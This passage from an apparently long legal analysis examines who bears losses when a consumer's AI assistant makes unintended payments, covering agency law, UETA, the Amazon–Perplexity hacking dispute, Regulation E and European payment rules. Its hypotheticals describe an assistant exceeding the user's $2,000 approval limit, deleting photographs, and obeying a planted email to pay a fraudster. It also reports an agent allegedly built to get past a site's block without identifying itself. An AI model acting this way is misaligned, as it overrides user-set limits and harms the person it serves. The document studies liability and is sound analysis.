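The court held that in a busy wartime harbour the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. The owner recovered in full for the collision damage, which a man on board could not have prevented, but had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking. Hand also limited this duty, writing that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The same limit seems sensible for Maya. She may have to react when something looks wrong, but an assistant she had to watch all day would be useless.

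All the figures in this example are invented. Each user of an assistant has a 0.2% chance per year of losing $5,000 through a payment to a fraudster, so the expected loss is 0.002 × $5,000 = $10 per user per year. A user who checks every action spends time worth $60 a year and halves the risk, saving $5. A provider that checks every new payee spends $1 per user and cuts the risk by 80%, saving $8. The last row of the table assumes that the two precautions work independently.

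| Precaution | Yearly cost per user | Remaining expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| User checks every action | $60 | $5 | $65 |
| Provider checks new payees | $1 | $2 | $3 |
| Both | $61 | $1 | $62 |

If the user bears the loss, the user will not spend $60 to save $5, and the provider has no direct reason to spend $1, so the total cost stays at $10 per user. If the provider bears the loss, it spends $1 to save $8, and the total falls to $3. With a million users, this cuts losses from 2,000 to 400 a year and saves $7 million.

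Under the Hand formula, the provider has a duty to check new payees, because the check costs $1 and prevents $8 of expected loss. The user has no duty to check constantly, since that would cost $60 and prevent only $5. A provider that makes the check has not been careless, so the user bears the remaining $2 of expected loss. If the law instead placed the loss on the least-cost avoider, careless or not, the provider would pay that $2 as well.

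The provider might add the check even if it weren't liable, since a well-informed user would pay $1 more for it. But it has this incentive only if users can tell which assistants have such a check and how well it works, which they mostly can't at present.

A more serious objection is that the figures are rarely known. In this example, the provider's check is worth its cost only if the yearly chance of a loss is above 0.025%, or one in 4,000. People outside the provider may not have the data to tell whether it is. The answer also depends on which precautions one compares. Reading a list of payments once a month takes far less time than checking every action, and a user who doesn't read the list might be careless. It is also hard to put a price on Maya's family photographs or her sister's medical privacy.

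Preventing a loss as cheaply as possible may also require more than one party. For example, a check on new payees might work only if the bank confirms the name on the account and the user reads the warning. If the provider bears the whole loss, the bank has little reason to cooperate unless the provider pays it to.

Finally, users who bear no loss may grow careless, perhaps switching off approvals or connecting accounts the assistant doesn't need. In the example, though, carelessness would have to multiply the remaining risk by 4.5 to bring the total cost back to $10. Some users may be that careless, but the average user probably isn't. A court can also leave part of the loss with a careless user, as the Second Circuit did with the owner of the *Anna C*.

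## Whether the agent's act counts as the user's own

The Hand formula would put much of the duty to prevent losses on the provider. A provider can reply that the assistant is a tool, and that people are responsible for what they do with their tools. If that is right, the law would treat Maya as having paid the bill twice herself, and it would hardly matter who could have prevented the loss at the lowest cost.

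### The tool argument

In full, the argument goes like this:

1. An AI agent is a tool, not a person.
2. Whatever a tool does in use is the act of the person using it.
3. The person using an AI agent is the user, not the provider.
4. Everything the agent does is therefore the user's own act.
5. People answer for their own acts, so the user answers for everything the agent does.

Treating the agent's act as the user's own suits shops, which would never need to find out whether a customer or the customer's software clicked "Buy". It also stops anyone from blaming a machine that cannot pay damages. California has gone part of the way. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, a defendant there can no longer argue that an AI caused the harm autonomously. But the rule doesn't single out the user, since it covers anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, and defendants can still argue about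 causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

Perplexity, an AI company whose browser can shop for its user, has taken both sides on whether an agent is merely a tool. In a November 2025 company post, quoted in TipRanks' *Perplexity says will not be intimidated by Amazon*, it wrote that software had long been "a tool, like a wrench" but was now also becoming labour, "an assistant, an employee, an agent". In court the following year, it argued that its assistant was mere software with no intent beyond what the user directs.

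The second premise works best for a hammer, which moves only as its holder moves it. If Maya breaks a neighbour's window with one, nobody else took part. But if the head flies off in normal use, people will blame the manufacturer, as they would for Matthias's exploding candle.

Suppose instead that Maya employs a housekeeper and leaves her a chequebook for the bills. The housekeeper decides which bills to pay and when, much as the assistant does. Maya has to honour the cheques because she authorised the housekeeper to write them, though that authority can have limits. If the housekeeper overspends, Maya can dismiss her and sue her for the money. Nobody can sue the assistant, so if the law gave Maya an employer's obligations to shops without giving her someone else to claim against, she would be worse off than an employer.

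Unlike a hammer or a housekeeper, software can change overnight because a company elsewhere has released an update. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegation that it blocked Perplexity's browser with a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and that Perplexity released a version that got past it within 24 hours. If so, a customer who gave the same order on consecutive days was using a tool that behaved differently, and had no say in the change. The third premise, that the user is the one using the agent, is then only partly true, because the provider is using it too, at least in the sense that it decides how the agent will respond to the user's order.

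The last step has a different weakness, because "answers for" is ambiguous. It can mean that Maya has to keep a bargain with a shop, or that she has to bear the loss once all claims are settled. The tool argument is a fair case for the first meaning but doesn't establish the second, since people who use a badly made tool can often recover their losses from its maker.

### Contracts that no human has read

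The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, is a model statute that nearly every US state has adopted. It calls software that makes contracts an "electronic agent", a term broad enough to include an ordinary online checkout.

Suppose the $4,800 in version C is the price of a new boiler, which the assistant orders from a shop that doesn't know about Maya's $2,000 limit. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. Trellis' *Automated transaction* reproduces Ohio's version, which also covers a person dealing with a program. So the shop cannot lose its contract merely because nobody at either end saw the order, but section 14 doesn't settle whether the order counts as Maya's.

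Under Section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. The other side may prove this in any way, including by showing that a security procedure such as a password check worked. The drafters' official comments treat the acts of a person's electronic agent as the person's own and describe the program as the person's tool. The comments come close to adopting the tool argument, but they guide courts without binding them.

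The drafters, however, assumed a program that stays within its preset instructions. They thought artificial intelligence might one day produce programs that act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition if it did. A lawyer for Maya could argue that such programs now exist.

The federal E-SIGN Act, passed in 2000, also leaves room for interpretation. Baker McKenzie explains that a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act does not define when an action is attributable, so a court has to rely on another source, such as section 9 or the law of agency.

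### The right to undo a mistake

Section 10 of UETA lets people undo some mistakes, but it protects someone who deals with another person's software. Suppose Maya visits a shop's website herself, types 10 instead of 1, and gets no chance to correct the number. Under Maine's version, in the *Maine Revised Statutes*, she can undo the order if she tells the shop promptly, takes reasonable steps to return the goods and has not benefited from them. The uniform text makes this rule mandatory, so the shop's terms cannot remove it.

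If the assistant orders ten boilers, Maya is in a weaker position. The section covers an error "made by the individual", and Maya made none. Her lawyer could reply that if the assistant's order is hers, its mistake must be hers too, which seems fair. She would still have trouble showing that the shop's software gave no chance to correct the error, as the section requires. Most shops show a summary before they take payment, and an assistant that clicks through the summary has had that chance.

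The user is left with the ordinary law of mistake, which seldom releases a buyer when the seller had no reason to notice anything wrong. A seller might suspect an error in an order for ten domestic boilers, but not in an order for one.

Maya would be better protected in the European Union or the United Kingdom, where a consumer who buys goods online can usually cancel within 14 days without giving a reason. This right applies whether she or the assistant made the mistake. It has exceptions, including hotel rooms booked for particular dates, which people ask agents to arrange.

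### Authority

In agency cases, American courts often turn to the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. Under its definition, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains, a principal agrees that an agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents to do so. Software cannot consent or owe an agent's duties, so a comment in the Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Under the same comment, when a program malfunctions unexpectedly, the consequences for its user are the same as with any other instrument.

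This supports the tool argument only up to a point. When other instruments malfunction, their users may have claims against the makers.

Courts could still borrow the tests for human agents. Actual authority comes from what the principal has told or shown the agent. Maya's instruction to pay the bills gives express authority, and her settings and permissions may do so too. If the assistant had paid several bills above $2,000 and Maya had seen them and done nothing, she might also have given it implied authority to continue. Otherwise the boiler falls outside its actual authority, because she had told it to ask.

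Apparent authority depends on what the seller could reasonably believe from the principal's own words or conduct. If Maya sends a housekeeper to the same shop every month and pays without complaint, she can't refuse the next bill because of a limit on the housekeeper's authority that the shop didn't know about. The doctrine fits less well when an assistant orders through Maya's account without identifying itself. The shop has no belief about anyone's authority, because it thinks Maya is placing the order. It would probably rely on section 9 instead and point to her password, card and address.

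On balance, the shop should win if the order looked normal, because it could not see the limit and Maya chose the assistant and gave it access. Frankfurt Kurnit is more cautious and says it is unsettled when a consumer's AI agent binds the consumer. The firm expects the answer to depend on the authority the consumer delegated, how the set-up looked to outsiders and what confirmations the agent asked for.

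A person can also approve an act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If Maya learns about the boiler and has it installed, she can hardly deny that she bought it. Jason Yeh had given his assistant no authority to book a table, but if he had turned up and eaten dinner, he would have ratified the booking.

It is harder to say whether users are bound by terms that an agent accepted for them. Most sites make a buyer accept terms, and an agent may click "I agree" without showing them to anyone. In *Building Responsible AI Agents*, Melcher, Culp and Harned warn developers that the user may then not be bound, which gives the site a reason to remove the agent or pursue its developer. They suggest that agents pause and show the user the terms, or at least record what they accepted. Pausing is safer for the user, who sees the terms before they take effect, but it uses up some of the time the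 agent was supposed to save.

The software is not a legal agent, but the company that provides it might be. Stern and Greenwood argue in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that a provider that runs a shopping assistant for its customers may be acting as their agent, as an estate agent does. The provider would then owe them fiduciary duties, which are among the strictest in law and include acting in the customer's interests and avoiding conflicts of interest. A court would look at how the customer set up the assistant and what terms both sides had agreed. Stern and Greenwood found that some providers already declare such a relationship in their terms, while others may prefer to call themselves independent contractors.

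*Mobley v. Workday*, a California discrimination case about software that screens job applicants, gives the idea some support. Frankfurt Kurnit reports that the court let claims proceed on the theory that Workday, the software's supplier, was an agent of the employers using it. The case concerned a supplier's liability to outsiders, so it is only an analogy for Maya's situation. But if her provider were her legal agent, she could sue it for exceeding the limit, as an employer could sue a housekeeper who overspent.

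### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

A buyer who wants to get out of a contract because of a mistake usually has to show that the seller knew about the mistake, which is difficult when only a program acted for the seller. The leading case is *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in February 2020.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it through an automated program. In April 2017 a fault on Quoine's side cut the exchange off from outside prices. The exchange's software began closing the positions of customers who had borrowed to trade, buying ether for them at B2C2's prices, the only ones on offer. B2C2 was charging about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market rate, and received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

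Neither program knew anything in the ordinary sense, so the majority looked at what the programmer who wrote B2C2's program knew between writing it and the trades. He had set 10 bitcoin as a fallback price for times when market data ran short, and the majority did not find that he had done so to exploit somebody's mistake. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract. Lord Mance, a former British judge sitting on the court, dissented. He would have considered what an honest trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he believed any such trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

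The majority's method suits a program that always does the same thing with the same data, because its author has in effect made the decision in advance. It is much less convincing for Maya's assistant, because nobody at the model developer decided to buy a boiler. Lord Mance's approach would work better, since a court can apply it without finding a human mind behind the program at the time of the sale.

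UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, came close to that position in 2024 with its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries are free to adopt. Under the model law, a party could not rely on an automated act if that party knew or should have known that the other side could not reasonably have expected it. Maya might not have to pay for a boiler at fifty times the usual price, but she would still have to pay for one at the usual price.

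### Getting into a service that objects

This section has so far dealt with sellers who were willing to sell. Some services don't want any agents in their customers' accounts, and Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is the main American test of whether the customer's permission is enough to give an agent access.

In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a browser that runs on the user's own computer and has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. If a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that Perplexity's agents were not welcome, and it repeated this afterwards. The dispute centered on Perplexity's choice not to send a line of text that would have identified the Assistant as an agent and let Amazon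 block it.

In its letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of hiding the Assistant's activity and breaking Amazon's Conditions of Use. Amazon sued in November, arguing in its complaint that a trespass using "code rather than a lockpick" is no less unlawful (Insurance Journal, 2025).

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar Californian statute. To win under the CFAA, it had to show that Perplexity had:

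- intentionally accessed a computer;
- done so without authorisation, or beyond what its authorisation allowed;
- obtained information by doing so;
- obtained it from a protected computer, which includes practically any computer connected to the internet;
- caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

For the last of these, Amazon counted the hours its staff had spent detecting and blocking Comet.

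On 9 March 2026 Maxine Chesney, a federal district judge in Northern California, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that applies while a case continues. She had earlier indicated that the decision was close. She reasoned that Perplexity's Comet browser entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's systems and told it to destroy the data it had obtained there. Chesney delayed the order for seven days so that Perplexity could appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. That court suspended the injunction, first briefly and then for the length of the appeal.

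Amazon's best argument relies on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (Ninth Circuit, 2016). Power Ventures ran a site that gathered people's social media contacts on one page, and with users' permission it sent messages through Facebook. The court held it liable for continuing after Facebook had told it to stop. The court gave the example of a friend who has a customer's key to a safe deposit box but is banned from the bank. The bank does not have to let the friend in just because the customer consents. Amazon argued that the Assistant was like this friend because it acted autonomously and took directions from Perplexity's servers. A company that holds millions of people's addresses and payment details also has good reason to want to know whether a person or a program is using an account.

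Perplexity's best argument is that the user's browser, not a Perplexity computer, contacted Amazon's servers, and that Perplexity received pictures of pages Amazon had already sent to the user. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has accessed the store's website. Its opening brief, described in PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026), added that Amazon's reading of the law would let platforms use criminal statutes to block competing technology that their own users had chosen. Frankfurt Kurnit worries that a platform could use this power to protect its advertising.

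### What the appeals court decided

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* and sent the case back. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. Judge Milan Smith (2026) reasoned that this means a person or company, and that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court decided that the user had entered Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity had not entered them merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions.

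Two other reasons supported this reading. The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, so courts resolve real doubts about its meaning against liability. And if Perplexity had violated it, Perplexity's customers might have been guilty of helping. The court thought Congress was unlikely to have intended that for people doing their shopping. The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had claimed, for example, that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method.

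McCarthy, who had called the district court's decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to AI agents, writes in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) that the appeals court appears to have agreed. The panel was more guarded. It acknowledged that *Power Ventures* pointed towards access by the company, but set that case aside partly because the earlier court had assumed access without discussing it. It also left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself gained access.

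The facts may well differ for other products. The court gave weight to the lack of direct contact between Perplexity's servers and Amazon's. If one of OpenAI's dots opens a shop's website from its computer in the cloud, the provider's machine contacts the shop's directly, so the comparison with Safari is much weaker.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left it in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint. Amazon now accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026), so the record may still change.

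Amazon has begun to rely on contract law. The court noted in a footnote to its August opinion that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In September, Amazon blocked Meta's Muse after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a notice that access by an unauthorised agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon also objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, though Meta says that Muse cannot see them.

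As the notice shows, if Perplexity's victory means that the user is the one who enters Amazon's computers, it also means that the user breaks Amazon's conditions. The ruling protected customers from a hacking charge, but it makes it easier for a shop to treat them as the party in breach and, for example, close their accounts. Banks that ban outside agents could make the same argument.

### Who owes the seller, and who bears the loss

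The Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other contexts, including under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as carelessness. A court could therefore treat Maya's assistant as her tool when it enters a shop and still hold the provider liable for what the assistant does there.

If the boiler order counts as Maya's act, she owes the shop $4,800 and the shop owes her a boiler. She can then claim against the provider for ignoring her limit. The shop has no part in that dispute, and Maya may have to pay the shop before she recovers anything from the provider. Her loss may be less than $4,800, because she has a boiler she might have needed anyway.

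In version A, attributing the second payment to her may even help her. If the $1,500 counts as her payment, the electricity company has received money from a customer who owed nothing and should normally refund or credit it. She might still have to pay an overdraft charge, and whether the provider must reimburse her for that is a separate question.

In version D, it hardly matters whether deleting the photographs counts as Maya's own act. No outsider relied on the deletion, so she could not be bound to anyone.

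In version B, the fraudster cannot enforce any bargain against her, since he knew she had agreed to nothing. Her sister's claim over the medical papers does not depend on a contract. But the $1,900 has already left the account, and whether the bank must refund it depends on payment law, which has its own test of what a customer has authorised.

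## Payments the user did not intend

Whether Maya's bank must refund the $1,900 in version B depends on whether payment law treats the payment as unauthorised. The test in American law is mainly who started the payment and how that person got into the account, while in European and British law it is whether the customer consented. Both tests assume that a payment comes from either the customer or another person, and an AI agent is neither.

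### The American test

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 covers electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card purchases and online transfers. Regulation E, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now administers, sets the detailed rules. The U.S. Code's *Electronic Fund Transfers* (2015) defines a transfer as unauthorised if a person "other than the consumer without actual authority" started it and the consumer got no benefit from it.

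The definition of unauthorised transfers excludes those made by someone to whom the consumer has given a card, code or other means of access to the account, until she tells the bank that the person no longer has her permission. The CFPB's official *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* applies this to a family member or co-worker who goes beyond what the consumer allowed, and holds her "fully liable" for the excess. In Backbase's *Who's liable when a customer's AI agent authorizes the wrong payment?* (2026), Kelvin Chen, head of policy at the Consumer Bankers Association, gives the example of someone who hands over a card to buy a sandwich and can't ask the bank for a refund if the other person buys a Tesla.

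The exception doesn't cover a person who got the card or code through fraud or robbery. If Maya had installed a fake assistant that existed only to steal her password, the thief's transfers would be unauthorised even though she had typed the password in herself.

If a payment is unauthorised, the bank cannot refuse Maya a refund on the grounds that she carelessly switched approvals off or clicked "Allow" without reading. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers* says that even a consumer who writes a PIN on a debit card keeps the same protection as anyone else.

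In a lawsuit over an allegedly unauthorised transfer, the Act puts the burden on the bank to prove that the consumer authorised it. Before that stage, the bank must investigate the consumer's complaint, and if it wants up to 45 days to do so, it must provisionally return the disputed money within ten business days. A bank that skips the provisional credit and fails to investigate in good faith can owe triple damages. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* describe a bank that broke the rules by rejecting disputes simply because the customer had paid the same merchant before. A bank that rejected Maya's complaint only because the order came through her usual login might be making a similar mistake.

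The procedure works less smoothly in practice than on paper. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which represents low-income consumers, says some people report that their bank credited the disputed money and then froze it again within hours.

### Deadlines, limits and the ban on waivers

The share of an unauthorised payment that a consumer has to bear depends on how quickly she reports it. The limits stand in eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, the government's online text of the rule:

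- If she reports a lost or stolen card or code within two business days of learning about it, she bears at most $50.
- If she reports it later than that, she bears at most $500.
- If she leaves an unauthorised transfer unreported for more than 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it, she may bear the full amount of any further transfers that an earlier report would have stopped.

*Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) gives the example of a customer who knows on Monday that a thief has her debit card but tells the bank only on Friday. If the thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, she bears $500 of the loss, $50 from Tuesday and $450 from Thursday. If the two amounts are reversed, she bears only $150, because her delay did not cause most of the loss.

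The $50 and $500 limits make sense when a card or code has gone missing. They do not apply to a transfer made without one, and a consumer who reports that kind of transfer within the 60 days bears none of the loss. Version B is between these cases because the assistant may have used Maya's real password, which she still has. Under a table for bank examiners, which Benton reproduces, her share would be zero because nobody lost or stole the password. But the Act itself allows up to $50 whenever someone used a card or code that the consumer had accepted. Her share is therefore probably zero and at most $50. Reporting late would not raise it to $500, because the higher limit adds only transfers made after the two business days, and Maya's single payment came before she knew anything was wrong.

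Section 1693l of the Electronic Fund Transfer Act (U.S. Code, *Waiver of rights*, 2024) bars any agreement between a consumer and "any other person" from waiving a right that the Act confers. The consumer therefore cannot give up the right to a refund in an agreement with either the bank or the assistant's provider. An agreement may still give the consumer more protection than the Act does.

The ban protects the right to a refund of unauthorised transfers, but it doesn't define which transfers are unauthorised. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reports that a bank's terms make customers responsible for their agents. The bank can argue that a customer who accepts such terms waives no rights and only confirms that the agent has her authority. The CFPB accepts that a consumer may have given a third party authority, but says that an agreement cannot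 limit her rights more than the law does.

### Three readings of an agent's payment

Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and so does the Federal Reserve's parallel version of the rule, as reproduced by Lexaris. An AI agent is neither, so it doesn't clearly count as the family member or co-worker mentioned in the official comment. A court could treat its payments as the user's own, as payments by someone she gave access to, or, if a fraudster hijacked the agent, as theft.

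A bank could argue that the payment was Maya's own because no other person started it. The Ninth Circuit's view that Perplexity's Assistant is a tool and not a person supports this argument, although the court was interpreting a hacking statute. The argument is too broad, though, because a burglar who sends himself money from Maya's unlocked phone is also using her tool, and that payment is not hers.

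Under the given-access reading, Maya gave the means to enter her account to the company that provides the software. A company is an organisation and therefore a person. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) similarly argues that if a consumer supplies credentials so that an agent can pay, the law presumes that she authorised the payment, even if she did not intend it. The given-access reading fits an assistant that runs on its provider's computers, such as one of OpenAI's dots, but it fits OpenClaw much less well because no company operates it.

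Maya's lawyer might have an argument against this reading if Maya had approved a token instead of sharing her password. Regulation E's exception applies when a consumer gives someone an "access device", meaning a card, code or other means that the consumer can use to start transfers. A token that only the assistant's provider can use may not fit that definition. If it doesn't, the provider would have paid the $4,800 without actual authority, and the exception would not protect the bank. The bank would answer that the Act's own wording, "other means of access", is broad enough to include a token.

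Only version B can involve theft, because only it has a thief. The fraudster is a person who had no authority, and Maya received no benefit. In the closest official example, from the CFPB's answers, a fraudster hacks into a consumer's phone and pays himself from her mobile wallet. The transfer is unauthorised even though she chose to put her card in the wallet.

A bank would prefer to compare version B with a scam. If a fraudster persuades Maya to send the money herself, American law usually treats the payment as authorised, because she started it. Lawyers call this the "Zelle gap", after a payment app that scammers often exploit. The bank could argue that the assistant stands in for Maya, so deceiving it is the same as deceiving her. In *AI Agents Can Move Money*, Jaupi (2026) quotes the lawyer Chanté Eliaszadeh, who says a court might treat prompt injection like stolen credentials, or might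 hold that users who deliberately gave an agent their credentials had furnished the means of access.

The comparison with hacking seems better, because Maya never saw the request, whereas a person who falls for a scam sees it and decides to pay. The fraudster got the payment by exploiting a known weakness in software. But he never entered her account or learned her password, so a court that reads "initiated" narrowly could still find that he didn't start the transfer.

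### What Maya would get back

The table shows the refund Maya could expect from an American bank if she had shared her password and reported the payment promptly.

| Version | Maya's own payment | Payment by someone given access | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: $1,500 bill paid twice | Nothing | Nothing | Does not apply |
| B: $1,900 sent to a fraudster | Nothing | Nothing | $1,900, or $1,850 if the bank can charge her $50 |
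| C: $4,800 paid without asking | Nothing | Nothing | Does not apply |

Maya has a further problem in version A because a transfer is unauthorised only if the consumer gets no benefit from it, and the second $1,500 probably sits as a credit on her electricity account. The Act also lets consumers complain about an "incorrect" transfer, but the bank sent both payments as the assistant had ordered, in the right amount and to the right payee. She has a better claim against the electricity company.

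Version C has the harshest result for Maya. The assistant broke the limit she set, and she probably gets nothing from the bank, whether a court treats the assistant as her tool or as someone she gave access to her account. If the $4,800 bought a boiler that she keeps, her claim fails anyway under the benefit requirement.

The first two columns of the table match, but they lead to different results if the user later withdraws the assistant's permission to pay. Suppose that after version C, Maya tells the bank that the assistant may no longer make payments, and it makes another before she can disconnect it. If the law treats the assistant's provider as someone to whom she gave access, her notice ends the provider's authority and the new payment is unauthorised. But if the payment counts as her own, the notice has no obvious effect. A user who has lost confidence in an agent should therefore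 notify the bank as well as switch the agent off.

In some cases she could also demand a refund from the company whose wallet the agent used. The CFPB explains that a business can count as a "financial institution" without holding anyone's account, if it issues a means of access and agrees with the consumer to provide electronic transfers. It must then investigate errors as a bank does. Some agent wallets might meet this test when they draw on a bank account, depending on who issues the payment credential. But the wallet company would owe refunds only for unauthorised transfers, so this wouldn't help Maya in version C.

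### Paying by credit card

If the assistant pays with a credit card, the Truth in Lending Act and its Regulation Z apply instead. The cardholder again bears at most $50 of an unauthorised charge, and the card issuer has to prove that the charge was authorised. But a charge is authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that goes beyond what its user allowed. If so, a credit card in version C would be no better than a debit card on the question of authority.

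Whether the user benefited also matters. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) cites a Connecticut case, *Citibank v. Gifesman*, in which a cardholder took $25 a month for letting another man use his account. The court did not let him call the charges unauthorised, even if a stranger had made some of them, because he had profited from the arrangement.

With a credit card, Maya can also dispute a charge for goods that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. If the assistant orders a $4,800 boiler and she refuses the delivery, she may be able to dispute the charge without showing that the assistant lacked authority. This won't help with a restaurant's cancellation fee or a service that the seller has already performed. If the contract binds her, she may still owe the shop money even after a successful dispute.

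In version B, the cardholder should have a strong case, because a fraudster who planted the instruction can't claim to have relied on apparent authority. The major card networks also promise customers zero liability for unauthorised charges on debit and credit cards, with some exclusions. Benton notes that if a bank's account agreement adopts such a promise, Regulation E requires the bank to honour it.

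These extra protections depend on which payment system the agent chooses. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower fees may send payments through new systems, such as those for stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a steady value against a currency. Shops pay less on these systems partly because their fees don't fund refunds like those the card networks provide. It's also uncertain whether Regulation E covers cryptocurrency payments.

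### The European Union

Under the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which applies throughout the European Union, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way she and her bank had agreed. If she did not, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. She has to report the payment without undue delay and within 13 months. The bank has to prove that she authorised it, and a record that someone used her credentials is not necessarily enough.

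The directive has no equivalent of the American exception for a person the consumer gave access to. In version C, Maya can therefore argue that she never consented to a payment of €4,800. The bank will say that an order made with her credentials was consent in the agreed form. The outcome may then depend on national law on authority.

Carelessness matters much more than in the United States. A payer may have to bear €50 if someone misuses a lost or stolen means of payment, and nothing if she could not have noticed the problem beforehand. But a payer whose gross negligence caused the loss bears all of it. Maya's bank might call it grossly negligent to give a password to an unlicensed assistant that reads emails from strangers. She would reply that millions of ordinary people use such assistants. Nobody can be confident how a court would decide, and if it agreed with the bank, she could lose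 the whole €1,900 in version B.

Sharing bank account access through a licensed intermediary is safer. Under PSD2, the EU's payment services directive, a company that starts payments from people's bank accounts at their request needs a licence, and customers may lawfully share access with it. If an unauthorised payment goes through such a company, the bank refunds the customer first, then claims the money back from the company if it was at fault. This is close to what a user needs after an unintended payment, because the customer gets the money back without first having to find out who caused the loss.

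The directive also makes version B less likely. Banks must usually check two separate proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint, before they send an online payment, and the customer must be able to see the amount and the payee. If a bank skips a required check, the customer bears no loss unless she acted fraudulently. But if Maya sees "Plumber, €1,900" on her phone and approves it, the payment is authorised, and PSD2 gives her no general right to a refund for being deceived.

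Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in November 2025 to replace PSD2 with a directly binding Payment Services Regulation and a third directive. Under the agreed text, banks would have to refund customers deceived by someone posing as their bank. In version B, the sender of the planted email poses as a plumber, so this rule wouldn't help Maya. The new refund rules take effect only after a transition period, so PSD2 still governs a payment made in December 2026.

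### The United Kingdom

British rules on unauthorised payments come from the same directive and remain similar, with £35 in place of €50. They differ mainly on payments that customers make because a fraudster has deceived them. In *Philipp v Barclays* (2023), fraudsters had tricked a customer into sending £700,000 abroad, and the UK Supreme Court held that even then a bank has no general duty to hold back a payment the customer has ordered.

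A reimbursement scheme now softens that rule for transfers within the country. Since 7 October 2024, banks have had to refund customers who were deceived into paying, up to £85,000 per claim and usually within five business days. They may deduct up to £100, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. A bank can refuse to refund a customer who was grossly negligent, unless she was vulnerable. The scheme covers bank transfers but not card payments.

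If Maya herself approves the £1,900 payment to the supposed plumber, the fraudster has deceived her, so she should get back at least £1,800. If the assistant pays without asking her, her position is less certain. She can claim that the payment was unauthorised, but the bank may reply that she made it herself, through her tool. If she then claims under the reimbursement scheme, the bank may say that nobody deceived her, because she never saw the request. It would be unfair to let the bank rely on both arguments, because if the assistant's order counts as Maya's, deceiving the assistant should count as deceiving her.

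In versions A and C there is no fraudster, and the scheme does not apply.

### Banks, consumer groups and regulators

The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents American banks, published a white paper in January 2026 after a two-day meeting with banks, technology companies, regulators and consumer advocates. The paper warns that consumers may have to pay for their agents' mistakes, which "could be costly", because the usual cap on liability may not apply. It leaves open whether a user who connects an agent has handed over an access device, and what happens if someone compromises the agent. Responsibility is hard to assign partly because the user gives permission in advance and in general terms, and takes no part when the agent pays.

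The Consumer Bankers Association expected no quick change in the law and thought it might not need to change. It suggested private rules, like those of the card networks, that would bind developers and shops as well as banks. Its later article, *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking*, put more weight on clear rules and argued that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 had helped electronic payments grow by giving people confidence in them. That is also a good argument for refunds, though the association has an obvious interest in who pays for them. Chen complains that customers will come to the bank whatever the law says, since consumer AI tools "are not built for customer service or remediation".

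Consumer advocates mostly want to keep existing protections. In August 2026 the National Consumer Law Center urged Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee to reject any exemptions for companies using AI and to watch closely how consumer law applies to agents. But keeping existing law won't help Maya much in version C, because that law may leave her with the loss.

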